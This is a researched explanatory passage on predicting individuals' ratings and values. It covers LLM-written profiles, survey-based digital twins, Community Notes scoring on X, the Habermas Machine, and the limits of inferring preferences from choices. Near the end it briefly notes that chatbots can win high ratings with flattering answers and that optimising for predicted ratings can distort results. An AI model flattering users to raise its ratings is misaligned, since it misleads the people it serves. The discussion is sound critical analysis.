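- wants undocumented immigrants to have a way to become citizens
- is comfortable hearing other languages in public
- may hold liberal political views
- might distrust people whose politics differ from their own

The points about immigration and language look like restated answers. The point about distrust could be either a restated answer or a guess about what liberals are like, and the profile doesn't show which.

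### How much information a profile keeps

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each description of a person improves predictions. If p is the probability the decoder gives to the rating the person chose, then

usable information = (average of −ln p without the description) − (average of −ln p with it)

On OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers, the first average was 0.987. It fell to 0.870 with a profile and to 0.829 with up to 32 of the person's own answers. The typical probability of the right answer rose from 37% to 42% with the profile and to 44% with the answers. The profile lowered the average by 0.117, which is 74% of the 0.158 reduction from using the answers.

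The table gives the percentage of ratings predicted correctly on the four large data sets, using profiles generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last two columns compare the usable information with that in the person's own ratings.

| Data | No information | Demographic facts | Profile | Own ratings | Kept by demographic facts | Kept by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinions (OpinionQA) | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 81% | 74% |
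| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 4% | 76% |
| Toxic conversations (DICES) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 2% | 71% |
| Moral judgments (ValuePrism) | 59.2 | – | 77.3 | 77.9 | – | 94% |

Two smaller data sets gave very noisy results. Profiles kept 52% of the information in British opinion data and an apparent 220% in PRISM.

The ValuePrism figure is high partly because each "rater" is a single value, right or duty, whereas a real person has many values, which may conflict. When the decoder was given the value, right or duty itself, its accuracy was 80.1%, so the encoder had recovered most of the relevant information from the ratings alone.

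The other percentages may overstate how well profiles compress ratings. The encoder was given all the ratings used to write the profiles, but in the comparison the decoder was given at most 32 example ratings, or 16 for DICES. DICES raters gave about 400 ratings each, so the encoder often had far more evidence. The gains are also modest in absolute terms, with profiles reducing the average of −ln p by 10% to 12% on the three large data sets from real people.

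Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. They searched 100 profiles for the best set of two, four or eight, giving each person the profile in the set that best predicted their known ratings. Eight shared profiles kept 93% of the information on DICES and 77% on OpinionQA, at least as much as individual profiles did. Assuming that there are a few types of people therefore works quite well for these two datasets, but eight profiles kept only 46% on hate speech and 23% on ValuePrism. On DICES, even two profiles kept 60%, and they differed mainly in how easily the person found things toxic, much like the offset for severe raters in the Netflix model.

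### Predicting the rest of a values survey

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and trust. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, used it to test whether language models can infer a person's values without first writing a profile. They turned the answers of 93,279 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, a model read between 50 and 200 of the person's statements, then tried to pick the statement that person had selected on each of 39 other questions. The coarse version of the test merged similar answers, such as all degrees of satisfaction with life, while the fine version kept more of them separate.

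| Method | Coarse answers | Fine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Everybody's most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

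Given 200 of a person's statements, GPT-4o predicted their answers less accurately than a method that ignored who was answering. The other untrained models also scored roughly between 55% and 65% on the coarse answers. Michael Wojatzki and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2018, when they used over 100,000 judgments of about 2,000 assertions to predict who would agree with what. Their best predictions for individuals were only slightly more accurate than always predicting the majority's answer. Predicting the judgments of whole groups was easier, presumably because individual quirks largely cancel out.

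But the World Values Survey results show that individuals are more predictable than this suggests. Ordinary collaborative filtering, which looks up people with similar answers, beat the most common answer by about 9 points on coarse answers and 11 on fine ones when it used data from about 92,000 people. With only 1,600 people to choose from, its accuracy fell to 70.4% on coarse answers and 54.4% on fine ones. The trained Llama model learned from 1,600 people per question and slightly beat collaborative filtering with all 92,000. Training a language model therefore seems to reduce, but not eliminate, the need for other people's answers.

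The untrained models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems perform. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the same survey. However, it measures whether naming a country makes a model's answers resemble that country's, and does not test whether the model can predict individuals' answers.

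Jiang and colleagues also measured how evenly accuracy was spread across populations. They divided people in 13 ways, such as by income, calculated the standard deviation of accuracy between the groups in each division, and averaged the results to get an unevenness score. One version of GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were both right 63.7% of the time, but GPT-4o's unevenness score was 2.87 and Llama's was 1.94. Training the smaller Llama reduced its score from 2.97 to 2.22. Its accuracy rose by 18 points in South America, where it had been lowest, and by 13 in Oceania, where it had been highest.

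Some of this unevenness comes from the respondents' answers rather than the model. All the respondents from Oceania were New Zealanders, and their answers clustered around fewer options, which makes them easier to predict. A worse score can mean that the model has little information about a population or that its members disagree more.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a model of one real person, usually a language model that reads a long record of the person's answers and responds to new questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues built over 1,000 of them for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed each person for two hours, which produced about 6,500 words per person, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). The twins predicted participants' answers to a long-running American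 survey about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

The interviews are not public, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected an open data set, *Twin-2K-500*. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic choices and background. Each person spent about 2.4 hours answering, over four sessions in early 2025. The last session repeated 88 questions, and people's answers matched their earlier ones with an accuracy of 81.7%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7% for the twins, which is 88% of the human figure.

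A method can score well on these ratios without capturing anything about the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share particular articles. The researchers compared each person's answers with the answers GPT-4.1 gave as their digital twin. Accuracy is 100% minus the average gap between the two answers, as a percentage of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than other people.

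| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| (Random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers, including the 14 facts | 74.8% | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Inconsistency in people's own answers can explain only part of this low correlation. If people's repeated answers to a question correlated at 0.5, for example, a perfect estimate of each person's stable opinion would still correlate with a single answer at about 0.71.

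The full record improved the correlation more than the accuracy because accuracy measures how close predictions are to people's answers, while correlation measures whether people with higher answers get higher predictions. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point per person, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second ranks them correctly. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, so a model can do well by knowing which statements are popular with everyone.

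The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is a problem for simulating a population, but not necessarily for predicting individuals. Partial pooling also reduces variation when the evidence is weak. If predictions and answers have a correlation of 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers. But partial pooling moves estimates towards the average of real people, whereas the twins' answers stayed close to the model's default answers. On average, they differed from those defaults by 17.5% of the scale and from the real people's answers by 25.2%.

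Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the earlier survey, but none did better than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.23. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers correlated less with people's answers on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially respectable.

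Totals can match well despite such errors, as they did for GPT-4o's imitations of PRISM participants. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes the same point about surveys in general.

Written summaries did about as well as full records in these tests. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long gave very similar results. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) organised each person's survey history into their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. Across 100 respondents, two small GPT-5.4 models were about 1.2 points more accurate with this version than with the raw transcript. Sorensen and colleagues had found that raw ratings worked better than profiles, probably because their decoder was trained to predict from a short list of ratings, while a model without that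 training has to find the relevant answers among hundreds.

### Group membership or a person's own answers

Demographic facts take a minute to collect. The Twin-2K-500 participants spent over two hours answering questions and earned $37 each, and the correlation was only 0.05 higher with all their answers than with the 14 demographic facts. However, for Sorensen and colleagues' hate-speech model, one rating of a comment was more informative about a person's other ratings than 18 demographic facts were.

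The two results differ partly because the models had to predict different things. A person's ratings of some comments are closely related to their ratings of others, while a personality test is only indirect evidence of their view of hiring algorithms. The hate-speech model had also learned from other raters how such ratings correlate. Training on the earlier survey did not fix the twins' poor predictions, which suggests that closely related evidence matters more than a long record of someone's answers.

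OpinionQA is an apparent exception, because demographic facts predicted political opinions slightly better than profiles did. But the 11 facts included political ideology and party, which are closer to opinions than to background. Ideology alone predicted answers with 59.2% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for no information and about 52% for sex, region or income.

The World Values Survey provides a fairer comparison, because Jiang and colleagues trained separate models on each kind of information. Always predicting the most common answer was 65.0% accurate on coarse answers. Accuracy rose to 67.4% with demographic facts and 73.5% with 200 of the person's own statements. (The published table appears to have two column headings swapped, so these figures follow the reading that fits the paper's text and other results.)

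Predicting from group membership alone also concentrates errors on atypical members, as always predicting the majority's answer does. If most of a party's supporters favour a policy, the system will predict that every supporter does, even one who has repeatedly said otherwise.

Using people's answers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model can infer a person's group from their answers and then predict the answers it associates with that group. The shared profiles for OpinionQA largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the encoder was given no demographic facts. The twins given over 500 answers also responded more like the twins given only 14 facts than like the people themselves.

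A system could combine both kinds of information, starting from demographic facts and relying more on the person's own answers as they accumulate, as partial pooling does. On OpinionQA, the profile and demographic facts together predicted answers correctly 62.4% of the time, better than either alone. On DICES, where demographic facts predicted nothing, adding them to the profile made no clear difference.

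### Does the profile describe the person's values?

A profile can be easy to read and sound plausible without containing any useful information. One of Gemma 2's profiles of DICES raters described somebody who values open-mindedness, kindness and humour and dislikes hostility. Most people would accept that as a description of themselves. The decoder predicted slightly worse with Gemma's profiles than with no information.

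Accurate predictions don't show that a profile describes a person's values correctly, because different values or habits can lead to the same ratings. Someone who calls few comments toxic may believe strongly in free speech, miss subtle insults, or be clicking through quickly. The encoder often listed several such explanations. One shared profile combined a belief in freedom of expression with possibly failing to detect subtle toxicity. Others included inconsistent standards or a focus on the last message in a conversation. Such rating habits may help predict ratings, but they aren't things a person considers good or important.

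Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the decoder responds sensibly to the words in a profile. When asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% for a profile emphasising individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% for one emphasising the collective good. Gemini matched pairs of predictions to the right profiles 80% to 96% of the time, though the researchers had made the task easier by picking the pairs whose predictions differed most. The test shows that the decoder uses the profile's meaning, but it doesn't show that the profile is true of the person.

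The researchers left asking people how well their profiles represent them to future work. Approval alone would be weak evidence, since people readily accept flattering generalities. A better test would ask each person to pick out their own profile from two that predict their ratings equally well but give different reasons. If people couldn't do this, the reasons generated by the encoder would probably not be their own.

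People could also edit their profiles. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they agree. Someone who reads that they have a high tolerance for offensive language might correct the profile, or might decide they had rated some comments too leniently. In the second case, the edited profile could predict their old ratings less accurately but describe their values better.

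## Community Notes and the Habermas Machine: predicted judgments in group decisions

A system can use a written profile or a list of weights to give different people different answers, but some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether to attach a correction to a misleading post. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, models individual raters to make that decision. The Habermas Machine, an experimental mediator from Google DeepMind, predicts how each member of a group would rank possible statements of the group's shared position.

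### How Community Notes scores a note

In Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct posts on X or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system started in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. It originally recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large group of like-minded raters could get a note recommended by themselves.

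Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at Twitter, describe the replacement in *Birdwatch*. It is matrix factorisation with a single dimension:

predicted rating = μ + b(rater) + b(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model has the same terms as the Netflix model, but uses a single number f, called a factor, in place of each vector. A rater's offset measures how lenient they are, and a note's offset measures how helpful people find it regardless of their viewpoint. The model has no information about anyone's politics, but *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the model's results with ideological data from 13 countries and found that the model captures the main political divide.

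The note's offset is its score. In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if its offset was at least 0.40 and labelled it "not helpful" if the offset was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

Fitting minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each offset and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because offsets are penalised five times as heavily, the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and left-leaning raters have a factor of +1 and right-leaning ones −1. With these numbers held fixed, the best-fitting values for a note with ten ratings are as follows.

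| Ratings | Share helpful | Note's offset | Note's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from the left and 5 from the right, all helpful | 100% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 5 helpful from the left, 5 unhelpful from the right | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 helpful from the left | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 9 helpful from the left, 1 helpful from the right | 100% | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Ten helpful ratings from the left could result from a high offset, a large factor or both. The combination with the smallest penalty has a factor five times as large as the offset, so the note falls far short of 0.40 even though everyone who rated it found it helpful. A single helpful rating from the right raises the offset to 0.48, because a shared viewpoint no longer explains all the approval. X now has further requirements that make it harder for one person to decide the outcome. These include a minimum surplus of helpful ratings and a factor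 between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026).

A film recommender such as Netflix uses the product of the two factors in the same formula to predict, for example, that Joe will like a film less than other people do. Community Notes instead estimates that product to remove it from the score, and everyone sees the same notes. An error in a rater's factor therefore does no particular harm to that rater, but it distorts the scores of the notes they have rated.

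The 2022 version also ran the model twice. After the first run, it gave the notes provisional labels, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with authors of poorly rated notes. This removed about half of all raters and ratings. This filter excludes people who rate carelessly or in bad faith, but it can also exclude those who disagree with the majority for good reasons. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that contributors in the current system gain standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status, and that newcomers need enough standing before they can write notes. Under these rules, a contributor can benefit from guessing the group's verdict instead of giving their own.

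### What readers made of the notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users who were not contributors. In a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021, those who saw a note chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than those who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Readers also found the matrix factorisation notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

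The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the team used the same survey to choose between several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison tends to be partly due to luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. That survey included notes that scored too low for publication, which may explain some of the difference. In an experiment on the live platform, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost that post.

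These tests measured whether notes persuaded readers and seemed helpful to them, not whether the notes were accurate. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) cite earlier research showing that the algorithm can select accurate notes with broad support. But the algorithm has no direct information about accuracy, so it would also publish a false note that people on both sides found helpful.

### Notes that X doesn't publish

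Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes from data that X released in June 2026. X had published 10.85% of the notes. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the requirement for agreement leaves polarising content with too few corrections. The requirement makes it hardest to correct posts on the subjects that divide people most, but the low rates alone don't prove that there are too few corrections, since some unpublished notes are wrong or unnecessary.

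The rule also depends on what the model counts as a difference in viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because a second added little on their small data set, and they expected to add more as the data grew. Andreou and Sirivianos tested additional dimensions on 55.7 million more recent ratings, scored from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square error for hidden ratings was 0.377 with offsets alone, 0.309 with one dimension, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. Knowing who was answering improved the predictions considerably, unlike in the experiment with Fermi questions.

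Notes about Ukraine and COVID-19 have the most extreme positions on the second dimension, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. They had no direct measure of anyone's trust, and part of the dimension may reflect region or language. They tested whether the second dimension describes the raters or just the subjects of the notes by learning raters' positions from eight other topics, then using them to predict ratings of notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. Adding the second dimension to the first reduced the error by a further 0.064 and 0.070, and shuffling the positions between raters eliminated this improvement. Raters' disagreements on some topics therefore helped predict their disagreements on others, though the test can't show that trust in institutions was the reason.

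Notes that divide raters in this second way are much less likely to be published. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. Adding a dimension to the model would not get these divisive notes published under the current rule, because their offsets stay low. It would let X see that they have strong support from one group instead of lukewarm support from everyone. X would still have to decide how to treat them. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the current rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more lenient.

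Other notes go unpublished because too few people rate them. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them. If they had received as many ratings as other notes, X would have published about 11.7%, slightly above the overall rate. The most active tenth of raters give 61.5% of all ratings, so their views have a large influence on which disagreements the model learns to discount.

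### Delay and manipulation

Waiting for ratings from people who disagree takes time, and a misleading post can spread widely in the meantime. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) finds that notes are slow to appear and reports that X responded to this criticism in November 2025 by piloting a new way of combining scores. Faster decisions would have to rely on fewer ratings, which makes errors more likely. Chuai and colleagues point out that X keeps updating the scores as ratings come in, so even an accurate note can disappear after publication.

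Organised groups can try to exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed, but it lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though ordinary ratings could also have caused the change. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other times when this channel or another urged followers to rate notes.

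Raters can cause errors without coordinating. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated 2,000 raters and 2,000 notes whose true helpfulness was known. When everyone rated everything, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of helpful notes. It suppressed more when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side or varied more in leniency. More poor notes got through when raters had that same preference or when notes were more polarised. People choosing what to rate also affects film ratings, but in Community Notes a group can choose its ratings to influence the outcome.

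These weaknesses matter beyond X because Meta's community notes in the United States use the same open-source algorithm, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Community Notes needs ratings of a note before it can score it. The Habermas Machine predicts people's opinions of statements that nobody has read yet. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, who introduced it in *Science* in 2024, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, known for his work on how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. It works with small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

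1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A personalised reward model reads one participant's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each draft. It does this for every participant and turns the predictions into rankings.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the participants see the winning drafts.
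5. Participants rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements and repeats the procedure. Participants finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The reward model learned from other participants' opinions and judgments. It assumes that people who express similar opinions will like similar statements, so it can predict a new person's judgments from one paragraph of their written opinion, without any ratings from them.

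The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares every pair of statements by how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins. If none does, the method uses the strength of the majorities to resolve the cycle. The Schulze winner can differ from the top choice of a pooled reward model. When 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the pooled model puts B first, but A wins under the Schulze method, even though 40% of the group rank it last. B might seem the better expression of common ground, since nobody ranks it last.

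Bakker and colleagues' earlier version, from 2022, instead combined predicted levels of agreement, for example by maximising the average or by considering only the person who agreed least. Rankings give participants less reason to exaggerate, but, like Borda counts, they leave out how strongly people feel.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of up to five. Participants chose the machine's statements over those written by people acting as mediators 56% of the time, and thought them more impartial. The lead is small, and it doesn't show how the system would compare with experienced mediators who could talk to the group. But the machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes.

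Statements revised in response to criticism received more approval than the first versions. Groups were also less divided on the questions afterwards. Tessler and colleagues replicated these findings in a virtual citizens' assembly, with participants chosen to represent the British population.

The first-round statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. The statements written after participants' criticisms gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. The criticisms may have corrected for a voting rule that can ignore a minority, since people who disliked the first statement had the most to criticise.

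The evidence about individual predictions is less direct. The reward model was small and already dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose language model, mainly because it had been trained on people's judgments for this task. Removing parts of the system one at a time showed that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. However, the reward model could have achieved much of this by learning which statements people in general like, as the pooled model in PRISM-X apparently did. One test would be to swap two participants' opinions before predicting their rankings. If the chosen statements were just as popular, the personal predictions would have added nothing.

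In a similar test of the 2022 version, Bakker and colleagues left out some members' opinions without saying so, and those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. The system therefore used information about individuals from their written opinions, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the predicted rankings.

### Whether a prediction can stand in for a voice

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine embodies a very narrow idea of deliberation. It treats agreement as the goal, although bringing a disagreement into the open can also be valuable. Participants write opinions and vote on statements in private, never addressing each other, while the system works out a compromise. They also didn't decide what to discuss, because a language model drafted the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke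 offensive comments.

The design partly addresses this, because predicted rankings only determine which statements people see. Participants then rank and criticise those statements themselves, so a prediction does not replace anyone's final judgment. Participants mostly felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a particular view. Writing in private may help, because nobody has to defend an unpopular opinion in front of strangers.

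This answer does not address the objection that participants never reason with each other. If the purpose of deliberation is partly to learn from other people's arguments or to build trust, a statement that everyone accepts does not fully replace it. The answer also applies only while participants have time to check the results. The voter models based on the Moral Machine had no such check, because they were meant to make decisions too quickly for anyone to vote. An organisation that used the Habermas Machine's predictions as votes to save people's time would also remove the check.

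### What a wrong prediction costs, and who can correct it

When the Habermas Machine incorrectly predicts a participant's preferences, a statement they would have supported may lose the simulated election. In a small group, one error can change the result. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of correctly predicting which of two statements each person prefers, with independent errors. If all five members prefer the same statement, that statement wins the predicted vote 84% of the time. If they are split three to two, the majority's choice wins only 58% of the time.

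In a larger group, independent errors mostly cancel. With 1,000 people split 60–40, the same model would identify the majority's choice over 99% of the time. But errors may not be independent. If the model makes the same mistake about people who express themselves in a certain way, such as in non-standard English, adding more of them to the group won't average it out.

Although participants can criticise a bad statement, they can't object to losing a better one they never saw. Letting people see and correct their predicted rankings would help, though it would take some extra work. It would also let researchers measure directly how often the predictions were wrong.

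Community Notes uses people's own ratings and infers only the raters' viewpoints and leniency. If it wrongly places two like-minded raters on opposite sides, it can mistake their agreement for broad support and publish a one-sided note. If it misses a real difference between raters, it can withhold a note that should have appeared. Both errors harm the post's readers, most of whom have not rated anything.

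Raters can change their own factor only by rating more notes. Outsiders can check the system as a whole because X publishes its code, notes and ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos reproduced X's decisions closely. In an earlier version of their refit, a published note had a higher offset than a rejected one 99.3% of the time. However, X keeps only its latest data release online, so the June 2026 file is no longer available. The July release had only about a quarter as many usable ratings, so nobody can now download the data and repeat the full analysis.

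A false note can still mislead people when it is withheld from the public. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly claimed a video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note for public display, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted.

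The Habermas Machine's mistakes have so far affected only people in experiments. One proposal for using it with 1,000 residents would divide them into 100 groups of ten, produce a statement for each group, and then combine the statements ten at a time until one remained. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. But if a group's statement left out a resident's concern, the resident would have to get it restored at that stage, because later stages would use only the statements, not the original opinions.

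## Whether a predicted rating shows what a person values

Researchers have mostly tested these methods by comparing predicted ratings with the ratings people gave. Five problems would remain even if the two matched perfectly. Ratings may not be enough to establish what people want, and preferences may be the wrong thing to predict. A system can change the preferences it predicts, and training a model to score highly on predicted ratings can distort what people get. Inferring one person's views from other people's also has moral drawbacks.

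### The same choices fit opposite goals

What people choose depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that choices alone can't separate the two. They describe what a person wants by a reward function, R, which gives a number to each possible action in each situation. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then

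p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows a person's policy π and so can predict every choice the person makes. The observer still can't work out the person's reward function R, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Suppose Ana always picks the longer of two chatbot answers. She may like long answers and choose correctly. She may not care about length and pick the longer one out of habit. Or she may like short answers and choose the wrong one every time. All three explanations predict that she will keep picking the longer answer.

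The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity if we multiply the difference in scores by a number, β, that measures how reliably a person chooses the answer they score higher. If answer y scores 1 point more than answer z and β is 1, the person has a 73% chance of choosing y. If y scores 1 point less and β is −1, the chance is also 73%. The usual formula sets β to 1, so it assumes that people tend to choose what they want and that their errors are random.

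It seems natural to reject the explanation in which Ana is always wrong because it is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce π, so none can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd explanations add almost nothing to π:

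- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

One conjecture is that realistic explanations are more complicated than absurd ones, because they have to specify each bias, including details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Even without that conjecture, reversing a realistic explanation is enough to cause trouble, because having the person want the opposite and pursue it backwards makes the program only slightly longer.

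Adding other people's choices doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described for one person. If we can explain one person's choices by supposing that she doesn't want what she picks, we can do the same for a million people. Assuming that everybody reasons the same way helps a little, because if Ana and Ben make the same choices, we can no longer claim that only Ana wants what she picks. But we can still claim that nobody wants what they pick. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, made the equivalent point about one person performing several tasks.

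Errors that people share are a more realistic concern than complete reversals. If everyone overrates long answers because length looks like effort, the ratings will be the same as if everyone valued length. If only some people make this error, collaborative filtering will treat it as their personal taste.

### What assumptions about error can achieve

An assumption about how people err can rule out the absurd explanations. Shah and colleagues tested several such assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of agent, some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the twelve kinds also made random slips. Under each assumption, the researchers inferred the rewards from the agents' moves, planned the best route for those inferred rewards,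 and measured how much of the maximum true reward that route collected.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume random slips only | 79.7% |
| Learn the errors, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn the errors from tasks where the rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Learn the errors with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The method with no starting assumption about how agents plan predicted behaviour very well. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the same method when it started by assuming near-perfect planning. The rewards and errors it inferred explained the moves when combined, but the rewards were almost useless as a guide to what the agents wanted.

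These results come from simple simulations. The neural network could only approximate the agents' planning, which removed much of the benefit of learning their errors. For perfect planners, an exact calculation yielded 98.1% of the reward, while learning from tasks with known rewards yielded 86.9%.

We sometimes know what real people are aiming for. Participants in the experiment with Fermi questions presumably wanted to be right, so researchers could measure their overconfidence. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone's overconfidence about the weight of a whale may reveal little about their mistakes in a moral dilemma.

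Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a more general assumption, that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. This allows for many mistakes, but not for someone who always picks what they like least. It also gives more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. An observer who knows what errors a person makes can sometimes learn more from their choices than from a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one.

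These assumptions can be reasonable, but they don't come from the ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative, because they include a view of what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. But these judgments vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

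It is usually safe to assume that people like the films they rate highly. It is less safe to assume that chatbot users value flattery because they rate flattering answers highly. They may value it, or the flattery may be distorting their judgment of the answers. A model could predict their ratings perfectly in either case, so its accuracy doesn't show whether they value flattery.

### What a preference leaves out

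Even if Ana made no mistakes, her preferences might be the wrong thing to predict, because they follow from values and reasons that a rating doesn't record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other in that context, and then chooses. Ana might judge a blunt answer and a tactful one for honesty and kindness, giving kindness more weight when the subject is a haircut and honesty more weight when it is a medical diagnosis. A model that has only her ratings of answers about haircuts would predict the wrong choice about the diagnosis, although her values are the same.

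Giving each option a single score can misrepresent a person's values when they can't compare the options, because the scores must either be equal or rank one option higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. If they did, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better flat, would decide the choice, but it may not. The person may still pick an option if a survey requires it, and the model will then treat their answer as a preference.

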